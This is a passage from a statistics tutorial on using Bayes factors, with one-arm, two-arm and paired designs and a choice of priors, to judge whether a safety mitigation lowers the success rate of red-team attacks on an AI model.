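Analysts usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is zero when the mitigation does nothing. A fall from 30% to 15% is a difference of −15 points, a ratio of 0.5 and an odds ratio of 0.41, with a logarithm of −0.89. Here is what each of those effects would do to a system with a different baseline:

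| Baseline rate | Difference of −15 points | Risk ratio of 0.5 | Odds ratio of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | impossible | 1% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 90% | 75% | 45% | 79% |

The choice of scale matters when the expected effect comes from a trial on another model or another set of attacks, because the team has to apply it to a new baseline. The best scale is the one on which the effect would stay roughly constant across baselines. If a filter blocks half of the requests that would otherwise have succeeded, whatever the attack, its risk ratio is 0.5 at every baseline. Safety training that makes the model somewhat more resistant to every attack might instead have a roughly constant odds ratio, with little effect on the success rate of attacks that nearly always work, but a team would have to check that guess.

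The risk difference is easiest to explain to a decision-maker, since it is the number of attacks prevented per hundred, but it is a poor scale for predictions at low rates. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, point out that moving from 5% to 10% is the same difference as moving from 50% to 55%, yet the first doubles the rate and the second raises it by a tenth. On the log odds scale, the two changes are about 0.75 and 0.20. They recommend putting the prior on the log odds ratio when comparing two proportions, which also keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 100%. A team can still discuss the expected effect as a ratio and convert it to the log odds scale before the calculation.

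### Where the effect size comes from

An alternative hypothesis adds assumptions to a theory so that it makes numerical predictions. *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* says these assumptions should be simple and informed by scientific evidence, like any other assumption that connects a theory to an experiment. For a mitigation, the evidence can come from earlier trials or from how the mitigation works. The developer's needs can also suggest a number, but that number is easy to misuse.

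Earlier trials seldom agree on the size of an effect. *Shifting norms, static behaviour* tested whether hearing that other people are eating less meat changes what people want to eat. It drew on previous studies with differences equivalent to nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, another study with a difference of 0.4 and a pilot with a difference of 4.15, and used about 5 points as the scale of a half-normal distribution. Readers can see where that number came from and object to it, even though it wasn't derived precisely.

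A more formal approach is the replication Bayes factor, which uses the earlier trial's whole result as the alternative. H1 is the distribution of effects that are plausible given that trial, and the Bayes factor compares how well H1 and the null of no effect predict the new data. *Power priors for replication studies* (2022) extends this by discounting the original data. A discount of 0.25 would make an earlier test with 100 attacks count as 25, which would widen the alternative. This seems well suited to red teaming, where the earlier test probably used a different model and older attacks. The discount is hard to choose, so the paper gives it a prior of its own.

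*Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* calculated Bayes factors for 75 results from 12 studies. The researchers took the expected effect for each result from previous studies, then repeated the calculation with a smaller and a larger effect based on previous studies or expert opinion. Of the 55 results that were not statistically significant, 11 supported no effect by a factor of more than 3, 2 supported the intervention by a factor of more than 3, and 42 were inconclusive. The repeated calculations gave similar results.

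If there are no earlier trials, the mechanism can at least set a maximum effect size. In one of Dienes's examples, people score 70% on a learning task where guessing would give 50%, and a theory predicts that a bad mood makes them learn less. The bad mood can lower their score by at most 20 points, so the alternative is uniform from 0 to 20. Dienes later called this the "room-to-move" heuristic in *How Do I Know What My Theory Predicts?* An attack success rate of 30% can fall by at most 30 points, which justifies the flat prior from 0% to 30% in the table.

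Knowing how the mitigation works can narrow the prior further. If a filter only decodes disguised text, and a third of the successful attacks on the old system used disguised text, the filter can hardly cut the success rate by more than a third. The flat prior should then stop at 20% instead of extending to zero. Dienes allows a researcher to take such limits from other parts of the same data set, such as the arm without the mitigation, but not from the effect under test.

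The third candidate is the smallest reduction that would justify deployment. Developers often have this number because they must weigh a filter's benefit against the legitimate requests it blocks. But it makes a bad point alternative because an effect that is barely worth having, like the 10% reduction above, is usually too close to zero for a small trial to distinguish from zero. It is more useful as the lower limit of a range, though even there it may barely change the result. In another of Dienes's examples, imagined football practice improves scoring by 0.4 goals out of 100 kicks, with a standard error of 1, when real practice improves it by 12. A uniform alternative from 0.5 to 12 gives a factor of 0.11, and one from 0 to 12 gives 0.15. The factor depends mostly on the maximum of 12, which is also easier to justify than the minimum.

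### Alternatives that are too wide

A very wide prior favours the null, so using one to avoid favouring any particular effect does not solve the problem. Take the 5 successes in 40 again, and suppose H1 gives the log odds ratio a normal prior centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 1, half of the prior probability is on changes that multiply or divide the odds by less than about 2, and BF10 is 7.7. With a standard deviation of 10, BF10 falls to 1.5. With a standard deviation of 100, it is 0.15, which is evidence of more than 6 to 1 for no change.

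The data are the same in all three calculations, but the wider priors put more of their probability on implausible outcomes. A prior with a standard deviation of 10 puts about half its probability on attack success rates below 0.1% or above 99.9%, and hardly any on rates near 12.5%. Because the total probability is fixed at 1, the average factor shrinks toward zero as the prior widens.

Larger samples produce a related effect. Suppose a classical test gives a p-value of about 0.05 each time, and H1 is the flat prior from 0% to 100%:

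| Attacks | Successes | Observed rate | BF10 against a 30% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 102 | 25.5% | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 1,143 | 28.6% | 0.13 |
| 40,000 | 11,820 | 29.55% | 0.04 |

In the last row, the p-value would lead many people to reject the null, but the Bayes factor favours the null by 25 to 1. Statisticians call this disagreement the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox or Bartlett's paradox. The Bayes factor favours the null because a rate of 29.55% is much closer to what "exactly 30%" predicts than to what "anything from 0% to 100%" predicts. If H1 had been a fall of half a percentage point, to 29.5%, the Bayes factor would have favoured the fall by 6.8 to 1. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) shows in general that the same data can be evidence for or against a point null, depending on the alternative. It concludes that a comparison with a vague alternative may provide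 little information about how well the data support the null, and less as the sample grows.

This happened with data from a large aspirin trial, in which 26 of 11,034 people on a placebo and 10 of 11,037 on aspirin had a fatal heart attack. With a flat prior on each rate, Dablander and colleagues found a Bayes factor of 19.78 to 1 for no effect, but with a moderate prior on the log odds ratio, they found 5.36 to 1 for an effect. Under the flat priors, the two rates differ by 33 percentage points on average, while both observed rates were below a quarter of a percent. The observed difference was so much smaller than the flat priors predict that no effect fit the data better.

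Red teams face the same danger when attacks rarely succeed, but it is milder with 40 attacks at a 30% baseline. There, the flat prior gives a Bayes factor of 4.0 and the half-normal gives 12.7, so a careless choice makes the Bayes factor about three times smaller but doesn't reverse the conclusion. The flat prior is still a poor default. If a team reports that a Bayes factor supported no effect, the first thing to check is how large an effect was expected under H1.

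### The objection that no effect is exactly zero

Critics also object to the point null. A mitigation changes the model or the text it receives, so the attack success rate is very unlikely to stay exactly the same, and if the null is certainly false, measuring evidence for it seems pointless. *Bayesian Inference* (2010) acknowledges that point nulls can look artificial and impossible to test, since no experiment will distinguish an effect of 0 from an effect of 0.0001. A smooth prior also gives every single value a probability of zero, so the analyst has to assign the null a positive probability separately. The book defends this step on the grounds that anyone who tests the null already treats it as a possibility, which the positive probability expresses.

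Some mitigations can have exactly zero effect. A keyword filter does nothing against attacks that don't contain its keywords, and a filter that an engineer forgot to connect does nothing at all. But the objection that an effect is never exactly zero is fair for safety training, which changes the whole model.

People usually defend the point null as a good stand-in for "almost no effect". *Power priors for replication studies* says it is often unrealistic but usually a good approximation to a null concentrated tightly around zero. We can check this in the invented trial by using a peri-null hypothesis, a narrow distribution around no change, instead. Spreading H0's probability evenly from 29% to 31% lowers the Bayes factor for halving from 27.9 to 27.5, and spreading it from 27% to 33% lowers the factor to 24.3. With 40 attacks, the standard error of the rate is about 7 points, which is too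 large to tell these nulls apart.

The defence of an exact null fails in large samples. If 11,600 of 40,000 attacks succeed, a rate of 29%, the flat alternative beats "exactly 30%" by about 83 to 1. This is strong evidence that the mitigation had an effect, but the reduction is only about one percentage point. For a developer who considers that negligible, "exactly 30%" is the wrong null to test.

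An interval null deals with that case. The team chooses a band of effects too small to matter and compares effects inside the band with effects outside it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) stresses that this is a different question from testing a point null, because evidence for exactly zero does not by itself establish practical equivalence, and an equivalence test does not show that the effect is exactly zero. To choose the band, the team has to decide the smallest reduction worth deploying, which Dienes regards as one of the hardest things to specify.

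An interval null also does not fix an alternative that is too wide. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues compared two question-answering systems that scored 72.4% and 68.9% on 2,376 questions. A classical test rejected equal accuracy, with a p-value of 0.0037. They then tested a difference of less than one percentage point against a larger one, with flat priors on both accuracies, and got a Bayes factor of 1.38 in favour of the *smaller* difference. The prior probability of the smaller difference was only 1.9%, because two accuracies drawn at random from the whole range are rarely within a point of each other, and the data raised it to only 2.7%. The Bayes factor correctly reflects that rise, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it to mean that the systems perform about equally well.

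For a few dozen attacks, then, the point null is fine. The objection to it is right in principle, but switching to an interval null barely changes the Bayes factor, and the choice of alternative matters far more. A team should switch when its trial is large enough to detect effects it doesn't care about, or when it wants to claim that a mitigation makes no practical difference. It still needs a realistic alternative outside the interval. Someone who is certain that the effect isn't exactly zero has given the point null a prior probability of zero, which no Bayes factor can change, so only the interval null makes sense for them.

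### Fixing the alternative before the attacks

The Bayes factors in the table of alternatives range from 0.9 to 27.9. A developer who sees the data before choosing an alternative can pick the halving, while a competitor can pick the 90% reduction, and both would report a correct calculation.

The worst case is to take the alternative from the result itself. If the observed rate is 12.5%, setting the alternative to exactly 12.5% gives the maximum Bayes factor, 31. Dienes calls this double counting because the same data supply both the prediction and its test, which violates the rules of probability.

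Choosing the alternative after seeing the data also means that the Bayes factor can never favour the null. Suppose 10 of the 40 attacks had succeeded. If the team had committed beforehand to the alternative that the mitigation halves the success rate, the data would favour no change by 3 to 1, since that alternative predicts 6 successes and the null predicts 12. If the team had chosen its alternative afterwards, it would have tested "exactly 25%" and found 1.3 to 1 in favour of an improvement. The observed rate always fits the data at least as well as 30% does, so a Bayes factor computed this way can't fall below 1, whatever the mitigation does.

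Dienes is not very worried about abuse of Bayes factors, because every assumption is public and critics can recompute the result with their own assumptions. They also need the counts to do this, so the safeguard works less well inside a company, where the people who built the mitigation may also write the only report on it. An easy remedy is to record the assumptions in a dated document that the team cannot later edit.

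For the one-arm trial, the statement could read: "H0 is a rate of 30%. H1 is a fall in the rate, with a half-normal distribution cut off at 30 points. Its scale is 15 points because two earlier filters roughly halved the rate. We will repeat the calculation with scales of 7.5 and 30 points." With 5 successes in 40, the Bayes factor is 12.7 at the planned scale, 7.8 at 7.5 points and 13.4 at 30 points. All three favour the mitigation, but only two pass 10, a common threshold for strong evidence. When a reasonable change to H1 changes the conclusion, Dienes advises collecting more data or, if that is impossible, admitting that the result is ambiguous.

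## Computing the Bayes factor from two attack success rates

The one-arm calculation treated the 30% baseline as known. In the invented trial, it is an estimate from 12 successes in 40 attacks, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%. When both rates are uncertain, H0 needs a prior for the single rate that the two arms share, and H1 needs priors for two different rates. The two common ways to choose these priors can give very different Bayes factors.

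### A separate prior for each rate

The older approach gives each rate its own beta distribution. If a rate has a Beta(a, b) prior, the probability of y successes in n attacks follows the same beta-binomial formula as for clustered attacks:

C(n, y) × B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b).

Under H1 the two arms are independent, so we multiply two of these terms. Under H0 both arms share one rate, so we pool their successes and failures. The numbers of combinations cancel in the division, and what remains is

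BF10 = [B(a1 + y1, b1 + n1 − y1) / B(a1, b1)] × [B(a2 + y2, b2 + n2 − y2) / B(a2, b2)] ÷ [B(a0 + y1 + y2, b0 + n1 + n2 − y1 − y2) / B(a0, b0)].

Subscript 1 refers to the arm without the mitigation, subscript 2 to the arm with it, and subscript 0 to the shared rate under H0.

If all three priors are flat, meaning Beta(1, 1), the arithmetic fits on a napkin. Under H1, each count from 0 to 40 is equally probable in each arm, so any pair of counts has probability

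P(data | H1) = 1/41 × 1/41 = 0.000595.

Under H0, each total from 0 to 80 is equally probable. The total was 17, and if the two systems are equally vulnerable, 17 successes split into 12 and 5 with probability C(40, 12) × C(40, 5) / C(80, 17) = 0.0362. Therefore

P(data | H0) = 1/81 × 0.0362 = 0.000447

BF10 = 0.000595 / 0.000447 = 1.33.

The observed attack success rate fell by more than half, and the Bayes factor is 1.3. Someone who started at even odds would end with a 57% probability that the rates differ.

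This is partly because the trial is small, so a split of 12 and 5 is only somewhat unusual if the mitigation does nothing. It is also because the two flat priors put most of H1's probability on pairs of rates that the data rule out, such as 80% and 20%, or 10% and 60%. Only the small part of that probability near 30% and 12.5% adds much to H1's marginal likelihood.

The factor also changes a lot when a single verdict changes. If reviewers decide that one of the five successes against the protected system was harmless, the counts become 12 and 4, and BF10 rises to 2.5. If they instead find one more harmful output, the counts become 12 and 6, and BF10 falls to 0.8. A team with ambiguous outputs should calculate the factor both ways.

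Kelter's compact formula for this Bayes factor can mislead a team that replaces the flat priors with better ones, because it has no separate entry for the prior under H0. The formula is correct, but it fixes that prior at Beta(a1 + a2 − 1, b1 + b2 − 1), which is flat when the priors for both arms are flat. If a team uses Beta(2, 5) for each arm, which has an average of 29%, the compact formula gives the shared rate a Beta(3, 9) prior, and BF10 is 1.9. If the team gives the shared rate the same Beta(2, 5) prior, BF10 is 2.5. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), another popular choice, the compact formula does not work. It is safer to use the longer formula and state all three priors.

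### When no attack succeeds in one arm

Suppose a smaller trial finds 3 successes in 20 attacks without the mitigation and none in 20 with it. A developer could truthfully report a 100% reduction. With flat priors, the calculation is

P(data | H1) = 1/21 × 1/21 = 0.00227

P(data | H0) = 1/41 × C(20, 3) / C(40, 3) = 1/41 × 0.115 = 0.00281

BF10 = 0.00227 / 0.00281 = 0.81.

The result slightly favours no effect. The 100% reduction rests on three successful attacks, and if the mitigation did nothing, all three would fall in the unprotected arm 11.5% of the time. H1 gives this pair of counts a lower probability than the no-effect hypothesis does, because it spreads its probability evenly over 441 pairs. If the protected arm has no successes, the unprotected arm needs 5 for the factor to pass 3, and 7 for it to pass 10.

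A Bayes factor can be computed without adjustment when one arm has no successes, because it averages the likelihood over the rates that the prior allows. The ordinary estimate of the log odds ratio is infinite in that case, so analysts often add 0.5 to each cell of the table to make it finite.

Zeros in both arms are more dangerous. If 40 attacks on each system all fail, the flat-prior calculation gives 41 × 41 / 81, or about 21 to 1 in favour of no effect, which counts as strong evidence on most verbal scales. But no attack beat the unprotected system, so the mitigation could not have lowered the observed success rate. I would not trust any method that treats this result as strong evidence that a mitigation is useless, and the problem here comes from the priors.

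### A prior on the log odds ratio

Under independent priors, learning one rate tells you nothing about the other. *Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* (Gronau, Raj K. N. and Wagenmakers, 2019) repeats an objection to this from Howard (1998), who imagined comparing the rates of a virus in English and Scottish cattle. If 80% of the English cows are infected, an independent flat prior gives an 80% chance that the Scottish rate is lower. Most people would expect the Scottish rate to be near 80% too, and about as likely to be above 80% as below.

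The assumption is even odder for a mitigation, since both arms use the same model and differ only in whether the mitigation is applied. Someone who learned that the unprotected system's attack success rate was exactly 30% would have to conclude, before seeing any data from the protected system, that the mitigation had a 70% chance of raising that rate.

The alternative is to put a prior on the *change* between the rates. Gronau and colleagues use a model that Kass and Vaidyanathan published in 1992:

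log[p1 / (1 − p1)] = β − ψ/2

log[p2 / (1 − p2)] = β + ψ/2.

Here β is the average log odds of a successful attack over the two systems, and ψ is the log odds ratio. The null hypothesis is ψ = 0, and a mitigation that works has a negative ψ. Both rates depend on β, so easy attacks or a weak model raise both. The usual default prior for each of β and ψ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

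To compute the Bayes factor, we average the likelihood over β alone for H0 and over both quantities for H1. Neither average has an exact formula. Gronau and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which replaces the curve being integrated with a bell curve of the same height and curvature at its peak. They found that it agreed closely with a slower simulation method, even with five observations per arm.

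With the default priors, BF10 for the invented trial is 1.9, compared with 1.3 under independent flat priors. For 3 successes in 20 attempts against 0 in 20, it is 1.2, compared with 0.8. Both trials are still nearly uninformative. But when there are no successes in 40 attempts on each system, the default priors favor no effect by 1.3 to 1, which is far more sensible than the 21 to 1 under flat priors.

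The prior on β matters much less than the prior on ψ, because β appears in both hypotheses. An extremely wide prior on β would change the factor for the invented trial from 1.9 to about 2.1. The default prior on β is centred on a rate of 50%, so it pulls low rates upwards. Oddly, this means that someone who learned that the baseline was 30% would have to give the mitigation a 65% chance of making things worse, conditional on H1. A team that knows roughly how often its attacks succeed can centre the prior on β at that rate, which brings this figure close to 50%.

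### Entering a predicted effect size

The default prior on ψ gives improvement and harm equal probability. A team that expects a particular effect can change the prior's mean and standard deviation to reflect it.

Suppose a mitigation is expected to halve the attack success rate from 30% to 15%, which is a log odds ratio of −0.89. The alternative is then a normal distribution centred on −0.89, with a standard deviation of half that size, about 0.445, as Dienes suggests. With a 30% baseline, 95% of this prior falls on protected rates between about 7% and just under 30%. BF10 is 4.6, so the data favour a rough halving over no change much more clearly than they favour an unspecified change over no change.

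Because few people can say what log odds ratio they expect, the paper's R package, abtest, lets the user describe the effect as a difference, a ratio of rates or an odds ratio. The user enters a few quantiles, such as a median and the ends of a 95% interval, and the package finds the normal prior on ψ that most closely matches them.

Gronau and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented company that sells resilience training to keep new employees from quitting. The company predicts that training will raise the share who stay for six months by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 27.5. In the trial, 249 of 500 untrained employees stay, and 269 of 500 trained ones, a rise of 4 points. BF10 is 0.14, or about 7 to 1 in favour of no effect. This is evidence against an effect as large as the company predicted, but the training may still have some effect. If the effect is not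 zero, Gronau and colleagues estimate it at 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 12.2, and they recommend collecting more data. They also advise running the default analysis alongside any analysis with a strongly informed prior, since such a prior can greatly influence the result.

The vendor's advertised 90% reduction is no better supported with two arms than with one. The claim corresponds to a log odds ratio of −2.63, and a prior centered there with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a BF10 of 0.6 for the invented trial.

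### Why the two tests disagree

Dablander and colleagues applied both tests to 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each comparing two proportions. The tests could lead to markedly different conclusions, especially when the observed proportions were very low or very high. The aspirin trial is an extreme case: one Bayes factor favored the null hypothesis, the other favored the alternative, and they differed more than 100-fold.

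Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, reanalyzed the same 39 comparisons with an approximate Bayes factor that needs only a p-value, the sample size and a prior. The p-values alone had no clear relationship to the results of either test, but the approximation came close to the flat-prior test when it used flat priors and to the log odds test when it used the log odds prior. This indicates that the two tests disagree because of their priors rather than how the Bayes factors are computed.

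We can see how by looking at trials in which both arms have the same count, so that the data agree with H0 as well as they possibly can:

| Successes in each arm | Odds for no effect, independent flat priors | Odds for no effect, log odds prior |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 of 40 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 0 of 40 | 20.8 | 1.3 |

As successes become rare, the flat-prior test gives stronger evidence that the mitigation does nothing, while the log odds test gives weaker evidence, because the two tests measure closeness on different scales. If each arm has 2 successes in 40, the underlying rates are probably within about ten percentage points of each other, which is very close under a prior that allows differences of up to 100 points. But these counts reveal very little about the odds ratio, since they would often look like this even if the mitigation had halved or doubled the odds of a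 successful attack.

The ratio of the two attack success rates is usually what matters in a mitigation test. A change that cuts successful attacks from 4% to 1% is a big improvement, and a method that treats those rates as nearly equal will tend to miss it. Dablander and colleagues' advice to put the prior on the log odds ratio is therefore good advice for red teams, especially for systems that are already hard to break. The choice matters less at rates between about 20% and 80%. The independent test has the advantage that anyone can check it with a calculator. It is defensible if the two rates are unrelated, but I can't think of a mitigation trial where they would be.

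### Running the same attacks on both systems

So far the two arms have used different attacks. If the red team has a fixed list of prompts, it can run the whole list on both systems, and then each attack has two outcomes. The invented trial had 12 successes and 5 successes. Suppose these came from the same 40 attacks:

| | Beats the protected system | Fails against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beats the unprotected system** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
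| **Fails against it** | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| **Total** | 5 | 35 | 40 |

The success rates are still 30% and 12.5%, but now we can see that eight attacks stopped working and one started working. The other 31 attacks had the same outcome on both systems. Statisticians call the nine attacks whose outcomes changed discordant pairs and the other 31 concordant pairs.

The overall rates are equal only if an attack is as likely to beat the unprotected system alone as the protected system alone, since attacks that beat both add the same amount to both rates. H0 therefore says that each discordant attack is a coin toss. H1 gives a prior to s, the share of discordant attacks that beat only the protected system. Consonni and La Rocca (2007), in *Intrinsic tests for the equality of two correlated proportions*, derive the Bayes factor for a Beta(a, b) prior on s. With n discordant attacks, of which y beat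 only the protected system, it is

BF10 = 2^n × B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b).

With a flat prior on s, each value of y from 0 to 9 has probability 1/10 under H1. Under H0, the probability that y = 1 is 9/512, or 0.0176. BF10 is 0.1 / 0.0176 = 5.7.

That is more than four times the unpaired factor of 1.3, from the same totals. Most of the gain comes from the overlap. If the two systems failed independently, we would expect 12 × 5 / 40 = 1.5 attacks to beat both of them, and here four did. Some attacks are simply better than others, and when each system faces the same ones, a lucky draw of easy attacks can't explain the difference between the arms. The factor changes with the overlap even when the totals stay at 12 and 5:

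| Beat both | Beat only the unprotected system | Beat only the protected system | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 16 |

The table also shows that comparing 5.7 with 1.3 slightly overstates the benefit of pairing. With an overlap of one or two attacks, which is what chance would produce, pairing should help very little, yet the paired factor is already 1.5 or 2.0. The two calculations have the same null hypothesis but different alternatives. Under the unpaired H1, each overall rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. Under the paired H1, the discordant attacks can split in any proportion, and there can be any number of them. A small part of the increase comes from this change of alternative rather than from extra evidence.

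The two factors also describe different kinds of effect. The paired factor uses only the attacks whose outcome changed, here eight that stopped working and one that started, so it does not measure how much safer the system became. If the team had run 4,000 attacks and found the same two counts, the paired factor would still be 5.7, but the attack success rate would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. A report should therefore give the whole two-by-two table along with the factor.

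Statisticians have long disagreed about whether concordant outcomes, like those of the 31 attacks here, should affect the result. Consonni and La Rocca show that these outcomes drop out of the Bayes factor if the chance of a discordant outcome has the same prior under both hypotheses and is independent of s. They note that some statisticians think the total sample size should also matter, and one of their own methods uses the number of concordant pairs.

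They object mainly to the flat prior on s. A researcher who tests H0 presumably finds it somewhat plausible, they argue, so H1 should concentrate on values of s near the one H0 implies. A flat prior puts too much probability on lopsided splits and so favours H0. They propose imagining a small data set generated under H0, updating the flat prior with it, and averaging the result over all the data sets that could have come up. The larger the imaginary data set, the more the prior concentrates around an even split.

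With nine imaginary discordant attacks, this lowers the factor for the invented trial from 5.7 to 3.9. The complaint is right in general, but the effect is reversed here because the flat prior allowed for splits as lopsided as eight to one. For a split of seven to two, the same change raises the factor from 1.4 to 1.5. A team that predicts that four out of five discordant attacks will favour the mitigation can also use a Beta(1, 4) prior, which gives a factor of 13 for the eight-to-one split.

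Pairing takes little extra work, and I think teams should use it whenever the attacks can be repeated word for word. That rules out adaptive attacks, where an expert's next message depends on the system's last reply. Random variation in the model's answers produces some discordant attacks even if the mitigation does nothing, but this is not a problem in itself because they go in both directions equally often. They don't if the team picked attacks because they had beaten one of the systems and then kept that first result. Similarity between attacks remains a problem. If all eight of the attacks that stopped working were variants of one trick, the mitigation may have blocked only that trick, but the factor of 5.7 is calculated as if they were eight independent results.

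### Checking how much the prior matters

The team can now repeat the calculation with the other priors that it listed before the trial. For the unpaired data, with the default prior on β, different priors on the log odds ratio give these factors:

| Prior on the log odds ratio | BF10 |
|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (default) | 1.9 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 1.5 |
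| Mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 0.3 |
| Mean −0.89, standard deviation 0.445 (about a halving) | 4.6 |
| Mean −2.63, standard deviation 0.5 (about a 90% reduction) | 0.6 |

The first three rows are reassuring because quadrupling the width of a moderate prior hardly changes the Bayes factor. The fourth row shows the familiar problem of an alternative that is too wide. The last two rows differ by a factor of almost eight, but they are answers to different questions, so averaging them or reporting only the range would hide the evidence on each one.

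The largest Bayes factor that any prior could produce again comes from putting all the prior's weight on the single best-fitting effect. For the unpaired data this maximum is about 6.0, so no prior on the log odds ratio can give "strong" evidence, meaning a factor above 10, from these counts. For the paired data the maximum is about 22. If a team needs a factor of 10 to make its decision and the maximum is 6, it can run more attacks instead of debating the prior.

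Gronau and colleagues reanalysed a trial of whether the hormone progesterone prevents miscarriage, in which 1,513 of 2,025 women who took it had a live birth, compared with 1,459 of 2,013 on a placebo. The default analysis favoured no effect over a benefit by about 2 to 1. They then varied the prior mean of the log odds ratio from 0 to 0.30 and its prior standard deviation from 0.25 to 1, and plotted the results as a heat map. The result was stable, with weak evidence everywhere on the map, even though more than 4,000 women had taken part.

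Aust and colleagues describe a shortcut for estimating a Bayes factor under a different prior from one already computed. The new BF10 is approximately the old one multiplied by the ratio of the new prior's height to the old prior's height at the estimated effect. In the invented trial, the estimated log odds ratio is −1.10, where a normal prior with standard deviation 1 has a height of 0.218 and one with standard deviation 2 has a height of 0.172. Switching from the first prior to the second changes BF10 from 1.9 to about 1.9 × 0.172 / 0.218 = 1.5, which matches the table.

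The shortcut fails badly for the narrow prior in the first row, giving 0.6 when the right answer is 1.7. Aust and colleagues warn that the shortcut requires the data to be informative relative to the prior, and here the standard error of the log odds ratio, 0.59, is larger than the prior's standard deviation of 0.5. This will happen often with a few dozen attacks, especially with the informed priors a red team ought to use. When one arm has no successes, the estimated effect is infinite and the shortcut can't be used. The full calculation is better, and it takes a computer less than a second.

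### Software

For the log odds test, abtest takes the four counts and reports BF10 and two directional factors. It can also draw the heat map of priors. The package labels an effect positive when the second group has more successes, which is a bad result when a success is a successful attack. The team can either swap the labels when reading the output or enter the numbers of failed attacks, 28 of 40 and 35 of 40. If it enters failed attacks, it also has to reverse the sign of any predicted effect.

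People who don't write code can run the same kind of test in JASP, a free statistics program with menus. The tutorial *Bayesian Tests of Two Proportions* covers both the R and JASP versions and also stresses the advantage of a prior that links the two rates.

Two recent R packages compute the Bayes factor for independent beta priors. Kelter's bfbin2arm computes the two-sided and directional factors and is mainly a tool for planning sample sizes. BayesPower (Wong, Pawel and Tendeiro, 2026) has a function for two proportions, BF10.props, which takes the prior under H0 as a separate input and so avoids the trap in the compact formula. Its function for a single proportion, BF10.bin.test, also handles the paired analysis if the user enters 9 discordant attacks, 1 success and a null value of 0.5. The same function can test one arm against a known baseline, but only if the baseline is between 10%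 and 90%, so it can't be used for a system that attacks rarely beat.

Some teams will want to adjust for other things that affect success, such as the type of harm or the length of the prompt. The R package *BFpack* (Mulder, Gu and colleagues, 2019) computes Bayes factors for the coefficients of many regression models, including logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes. For logistic regression it uses a large-sample approximation, which is doubtful with 40 attacks per arm. It also sets its priors automatically, on the grounds that specifying good ones is difficult and slow, so the resulting Bayes factor no longer tests the effect size that the team predicted.

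A team should first test whichever program it uses on a case with a known answer. For attack success counts of 12 of 40 and 5 of 40, independent flat priors should give a BF10 of 1.33, and the abtest defaults should give about 1.9. If the flat-prior calculation gives 0.75, the program is reporting BF01 instead of BF10.

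## From the Bayes factor to a claim of improvement

With flat priors, BF10 for the invented trial is 1.33. It would also be 1.33 if the results were reversed, with 5 successful attacks on the unprotected system and 12 on the protected one. BF10 measures evidence for a change in either direction, so a developer who wants to claim that the mitigation helped needs to test the hypothesis that it lowered the attack success rate.

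H+ says that p2 is lower than p1, and H- says that it is higher. They give two more Bayes factors for the same eighty attacks:

| Factor | Value | What the team can write |
|---|---|---|
| BF10 | 1.3 | The results are 1.3 times as probable if the mitigation changes the attack success rate as if it does nothing. |
| BF+0 | 2.6 | The results are 2.6 times as probable if the mitigation lowers the rate as if it does nothing. |
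| BF+- | 32 | The results are 32 times as probable if the mitigation lowers the rate as if it raises it. |

All three sentences are true, but the last one leaves out the possibility that the mitigation does nothing, which is usually what a sceptic has in mind. It is also the most tempting of the three to put in an announcement.

### Getting BF+0 and BF+- from BF10

Computing the directional Bayes factors from BF10 requires only two more probabilities. Morey and Wagenmakers (2014) pointed out this shortcut in *Simple relation between Bayesian order-restricted and point-null hypothesis tests*, and it takes three steps to derive.

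The prior under H1 covers pairs of rates in which the mitigation helps and pairs in which it hurts. The prior under H+ keeps only the pairs in which it helps. Those pairs have a total probability of less than 1 under H1, so we divide by that total, which is the prior probability of improvement, P(p2 < p1 | H1).

Next, find the probability of the data under H+. By Bayes' rule, the share of P(data | H1) that comes from pairs with p2 < p1 is the *posterior* probability of improvement under H1. Therefore

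P(data | H+) = P(data | H1) × P(p2 < p1 | data, H1) / P(p2 < p1 | H1).

Finally, divide both sides by P(data | H0):

BF+0 = BF10 × P(p2 < p1 | data, H1) / P(p2 < p1 | H1).

The same argument with the inequality reversed gives BF-0, the Bayes factor for worsening against no effect. Dividing BF+0 by BF-0 gives BF+-, the posterior odds of improvement under H1 divided by the prior odds. BF10 cancels in that division, so BF+- does not involve the null hypothesis.

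For the invented trial, flat priors give p1 a Beta(13, 29) posterior and p2 a Beta(6, 36) posterior. One can draw many pairs from these distributions and count how often p2 is the smaller, or use an exact sum. The answer is 0.970. The prior probability was 0.5, because two independent flat priors favour neither arm, so

BF+0 = 1.33 × 0.970 / 0.5 = 2.58

BF-0 = 1.33 × 0.030 / 0.5 = 0.080

BF+- = 0.970 / 0.030 = 32.

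A rougher shortcut needs only BF10 and a two-sided p-value. In *Understanding Bayes*, Etz multiplies BF10 by 2 × (1 − p/2). With p = 0.056, the adjusted factor is 2.59.

### How much a direction can add

A posterior probability can't exceed 1, so if the prior gives each direction a probability of one half, specifying the direction can at most double the Bayes factor. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rationale and Origin of the One-Sided Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, a blog post by Wagenmakers, traces this to Harold Jeffreys, who distinguished three cases. They look like this with 40 attacks per arm and flat priors:

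| Successes without and with the mitigation | BF10 | BF+0 | BF+- |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 5 | 1.33 | 2.58 | 32 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 5 and 12 | 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

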